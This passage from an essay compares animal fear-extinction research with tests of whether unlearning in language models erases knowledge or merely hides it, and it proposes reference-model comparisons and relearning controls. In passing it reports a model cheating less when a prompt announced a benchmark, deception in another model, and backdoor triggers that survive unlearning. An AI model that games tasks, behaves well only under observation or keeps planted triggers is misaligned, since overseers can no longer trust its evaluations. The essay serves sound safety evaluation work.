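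new V = V + a × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and a is the learning rate. If a is 0.2 and V starts at 1, ten tones without a shock reduce V to about 0.11. With enough of them, almost nothing remains, so the rat should have to learn the fear again from the beginning.

This theory treats extinction as removal, but researchers now widely accept that this is wrong, according to *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017). *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews four ways the fear can return and argues that extinction adds a second meaning to the tone and leaves the first in place. The surroundings then determine which meaning the animal retrieves, much as a shout of "Fire!" means different things in a cinema and at a shooting range.

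| Test | What experimenters do after extinction | Nearest test for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (spontaneous recovery) | Wait, then play the tone again | None, if the model and its use stay the same |
| Changed context (renewal) | Play the tone in a different place | Ask in another format or language, or without signs of a test |
| Re-exposure (reinstatement) | Give the shock alone, then play the tone | Train on related text that doesn't contain the answers |
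| Fast relearning (reacquisition) | Pair the tone with the shock again | Train on the forgotten material and compare with a never-trained control |

Testing again after a delay carries over worst to AI models. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 articles, most of which tested people about a day after extinction, but a model's file does not change when it is left for a day. Bouton suggests, however, that time may act as a gradual change of context, and this idea does apply to models. A year after release, people may be using the same model with new tools and asking it about events that its safety training did not cover.

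Changing the context is a much more useful test. In one experiment that Bouton describes, rats had eight pairings of a signal with a shock, followed by 84 extinction trials, in which the signal was presented alone. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of these trials, but after all 84, the fear still returned when the experimenters put them back where they had learned it. In another experiment, 100 extinction trials were no better than 20 at preventing this return. The fear also seems to return when the memory is older. *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning* describes the same effect in rats that began extinction 27 days after learning the fear.

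More safety training in the same format may likewise do little for behaviour in other formats. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when a line in the prompt announced a benchmark, which looks much like fear that is absent only in the room where extinction took place. QwQ's honesty training gave a better result, because deception remained rare when the testers changed or removed the instructions.

In related experiments that Bouton describes, animals received a brief extra cue from time to time during extinction, and less of their fear returned when the cue appeared again just before the final test. Testers of models should therefore look for cues that their tests share with the safety training, such as a standard opening instruction, and repeat the tests without them. Otherwise they may be measuring the effect of the cues.

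Re-exposure resembles the recovery tests in which ten biology texts brought back most of what RMU had hidden. In rats, a few shocks without the tone can make the tone frightening again, though in Bouton's experiments this happened only if the shocks came in the place where the rats later heard the tone. In both cases the old response returns without further training on the original association. The likeness is rough, because the tone used to predict the shock, while the ten texts were about other parts of biology.

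### Fast and slow relearning

Research on conditioning has a version of the never-trained control, which pain medicine lacks. Bouton cites work in which, after extinction, rabbits relearned to blink at a signal faster than rabbits learned to blink at a new one. The speed of learning from scratch is the baseline, as it is in the best recovery tests for models.

But relearning after extinction can be slower than the original learning in fear conditioning and in learned dislike of a taste, especially after many extinction trials. Bouton reports that this can happen even when other tests confirm that the original learning survives. Bouton suggests that the surroundings keep reminding the animal of extinction. When the experimenters moved the animals elsewhere, relearning sped up.

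DETER's slow relearning leaves open whether the models hold any hidden medical knowledge. Bouton's results suggest repeating the relearning in another "place", for example with medical conversations or translated text instead of research papers. If the DETER model then learned much faster than a never-trained control given the same material, it probably already held some of that knowledge. If it stayed slower with every kind of text, hidden knowledge would look less likely.

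Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that a different kind of extinction can erase a memory. They worked with mice that learned to expect sugar water after a tone, not with fear. According to their theory, the mouse stores how often a reward has had the tone before it, and works out from this how likely a reward is after the tone:

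P(reward after tone) = P(tone before reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(tone)

Suppose a mouse hears a tone on half of all trials and gets a reward on a quarter of them, always after the tone. The mouse stores the share of rewards that followed the tone, which is 1, and its predicted chance of a reward after the tone is 1 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. When the rewards stop, P(reward) falls to zero and the mouse stops licking in anticipation. But the stored value can change only when a reward arrives, so it stays at 1, and the old behaviour returns soon after the rewards do. To erase the memory, the mouse has to receive rewards without hearing the tone first.

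Mice first heard two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time. One group then had standard extinction, in which they heard only A and got no reward after it. The other group also got nothing after A but continued to hear B, with its usual rewards. Later both groups had standard extinction of B, and finally both tones were followed by rewards again. The first group resumed licking after A within a few trials. The second group relearned A about as slowly as it had first learned it, and 40% of its mice never relearned it, compared with none in the first group. In another group, the rewarded B trials came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A, and these mice also relearned A more slowly than B.

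Tone B makes this a strong design because each mouse serves as its own comparison. In the second group, relearning of B stayed fast, so the slow relearning of A can't be due to a general loss of learning ability. It is less certain that the memory of A was gone. Jeong and colleagues treat a return to the original learning speed as a sign of erasure, but a mouse that already knows how the experiment works might learn a new tone faster than its first. An equally experienced mouse that had never heard A would be a better baseline. Erasure alone also doesn't easily explain why some mice never relearned A. Jeong and colleagues suggest that these mice had become hesitant to act on an association that had once stopped holding, which would be an obstacle to learning and not just an absence of memory.

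Other attempts to make extinction last have had mixed success. Gershman and colleagues discuss experiments in which rats and people were exposed to the tone or other signal once, ten minutes to an hour before extinction, and then showed less fear at the final test. Jeong and colleagues say the results of such modified procedures vary across studies.

On balance, research on learned fear is a better guide than pain medicine to how a trained-away response might return and to the variety of conditions a tester should try. Fear research is less helpful on placebo responses, patient dropout and keeping a treatment going, which pain researchers have more experience with.

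### Tests that compare a model with a reference

Yoon and colleagues propose tests for any developer who claims to have achieved unlearning in the strict sense that the paper defines. The developer should name a reference model, ideally one retrained with the same settings but without the forget set, and say where it came from. If the reference is a substitute, the developer should also explain which features of the ideal model it lacks.

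The next step is to measure how far the treated model is from the reference, as well as how badly it answers questions about the material it was meant to forget. Testers can compare the probabilities the two models give to the same answers. They can also run membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. They should test both models with reworded questions and deliberate attempts to draw out the material. Yoon and colleagues also want testers to compare the two models' usefulness on other tasks.

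They add tests for skills and habits that the model gained from the forget set:

- For a general skill, such as mathematical reasoning, testers should use new problems unlike those in the forget set.
- Recovery tests should give the treated model and the reference the same harmless fine-tuning, or another change such as rounding, and check whether forgotten material returns only in the treated model.
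- If someone planted examples that make a model misbehave when it meets a trigger phrase, testers should measure how often the trigger still works. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of such examples.

Existing benchmarks only partly follow this approach. TOFU, the test about invented authors, originally compared each treated model with a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers used its questions without the retrained model and counted a treated model as successful if it failed to give the old answers. WMDP's questions have no defined forget set, so they regard it as a measure of suppressed capability.

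One objection is that the reference itself may behave badly. A model retrained without some documents may invent plausible answers about them, and a company might prefer it to say "I don't know". Yoon and colleagues reply that this is a different goal, which the company should name and test separately. They would accept "unlearning" as a general label if researchers added a qualifier such as "data" or "behaviour" and tied each kind to its own standard of evidence. That compromise seems workable, since people are unlikely to abandon such a convenient word.

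The proposal does not specify how much training a recovery test should use. With too little, the test may miss surviving knowledge, while too much will teach the subject to any model. The best protection against both errors is to compare the treated model with a control at several points during training.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has applied unlearning to a model that knew a dangerous subject. A tester has 1,000 four-option questions on the subject, so guessing would score 25%. The tester also has a control model of the same size that was never trained on the subject. The tester gives both models equal further training on text that covers the subject but doesn't state the answers.

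| Model | Before further training (%) | After further training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | – |
| Unlearned | 29 | 58 |
| Never-trained control | 30 | 34 |

The scores before further training make the method look excellent. The original model was 39 points above guessing, and unlearning took away 35 of them:

visible drop = (64 − 29) ÷ (64 − 25) = 35 ÷ 39 ≈ 90%

The unlearned model even scores slightly below the control. But the same training then raises the control by 4 points and the unlearned model by 29. The control's new score, 34%, shows what a model can achieve from this training without earlier knowledge. Measured from there, the original model's advantage was 30 points, and the unlearned model has regained 24 of them:

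advantage recovered = (58 − 34) ÷ (64 − 34) = 24 ÷ 30 = 80%

Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, and the right verdict is suppression.

The 80% assumes that the original model would still score 64% after the same training. If it rose to 68%, the advantage would be 34 points and the recovered share 71%, so the tester should also retrain a copy of the original, as Deeb and Roger did. A simpler formula divides the points regained by the points lost, without using the control, and gives 29 ÷ 35, or 83%. Anderson and colleagues note that fear researchers also use several methods to calculate a common index of how well extinction lasts, and that this freedom may make results harder to replicate. Model testers would do well to choose their formula before they see the scores.

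With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the 24-point gap is about 4 points either way. With 50 questions, it would be about 19 points, and the gap could plausibly be as small as 5. Neither margin accounts for chance differences between training runs, so the tester should repeat the training if possible.

### What would change the verdict

Different scores after the further training would lead to different conclusions.

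| Unlearned (%) | Control (%) | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 56 | The text taught both models most of the answers, so the test can't show what survived |
| 35 | 34 | This training brought back no detectable knowledge |
| 26 | 34 | The treatment makes the subject harder to learn, and knowledge may or may not remain |

If the scores were 58% and 56%, the tester should repeat the experiment with less text, or with text further from the questions. Scores of 35% and 34% are what we would expect from removal, but a single kind of training can miss hidden knowledge. The case for removal would become strong only if the two models also scored about the same with other texts, longer training, rounding and written answers. If the unlearned model reached only 26%, it would resemble DETER, and the tester could try relearning in a different format.

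The verdict of suppression could also be wrong if the control is a poor match, for example because it had less training overall and is slower to learn anything. To check, the tester could teach both models a harmless subject that is new to them. If the unlearned model also learned the harmless subject much faster, its 24-point lead on the dangerous subject would be weaker evidence of surviving knowledge. A control that had accidentally learned some of the dangerous material would cause the opposite error, because the control's score would be too high and the recovered share too low.

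If the unlearned model's scores on every subject had collapsed and then recovered together, the method probably damaged the model generally instead of targeting the dangerous subject. The model would still have retained the answers on that subject, since the control didn't learn them from the same text.

Finally, the tester could measure how much training each model needs to reach 58%. If the unlearned model needed ten documents and the control needed 400, the gap would confirm that the unlearned model had a head start.
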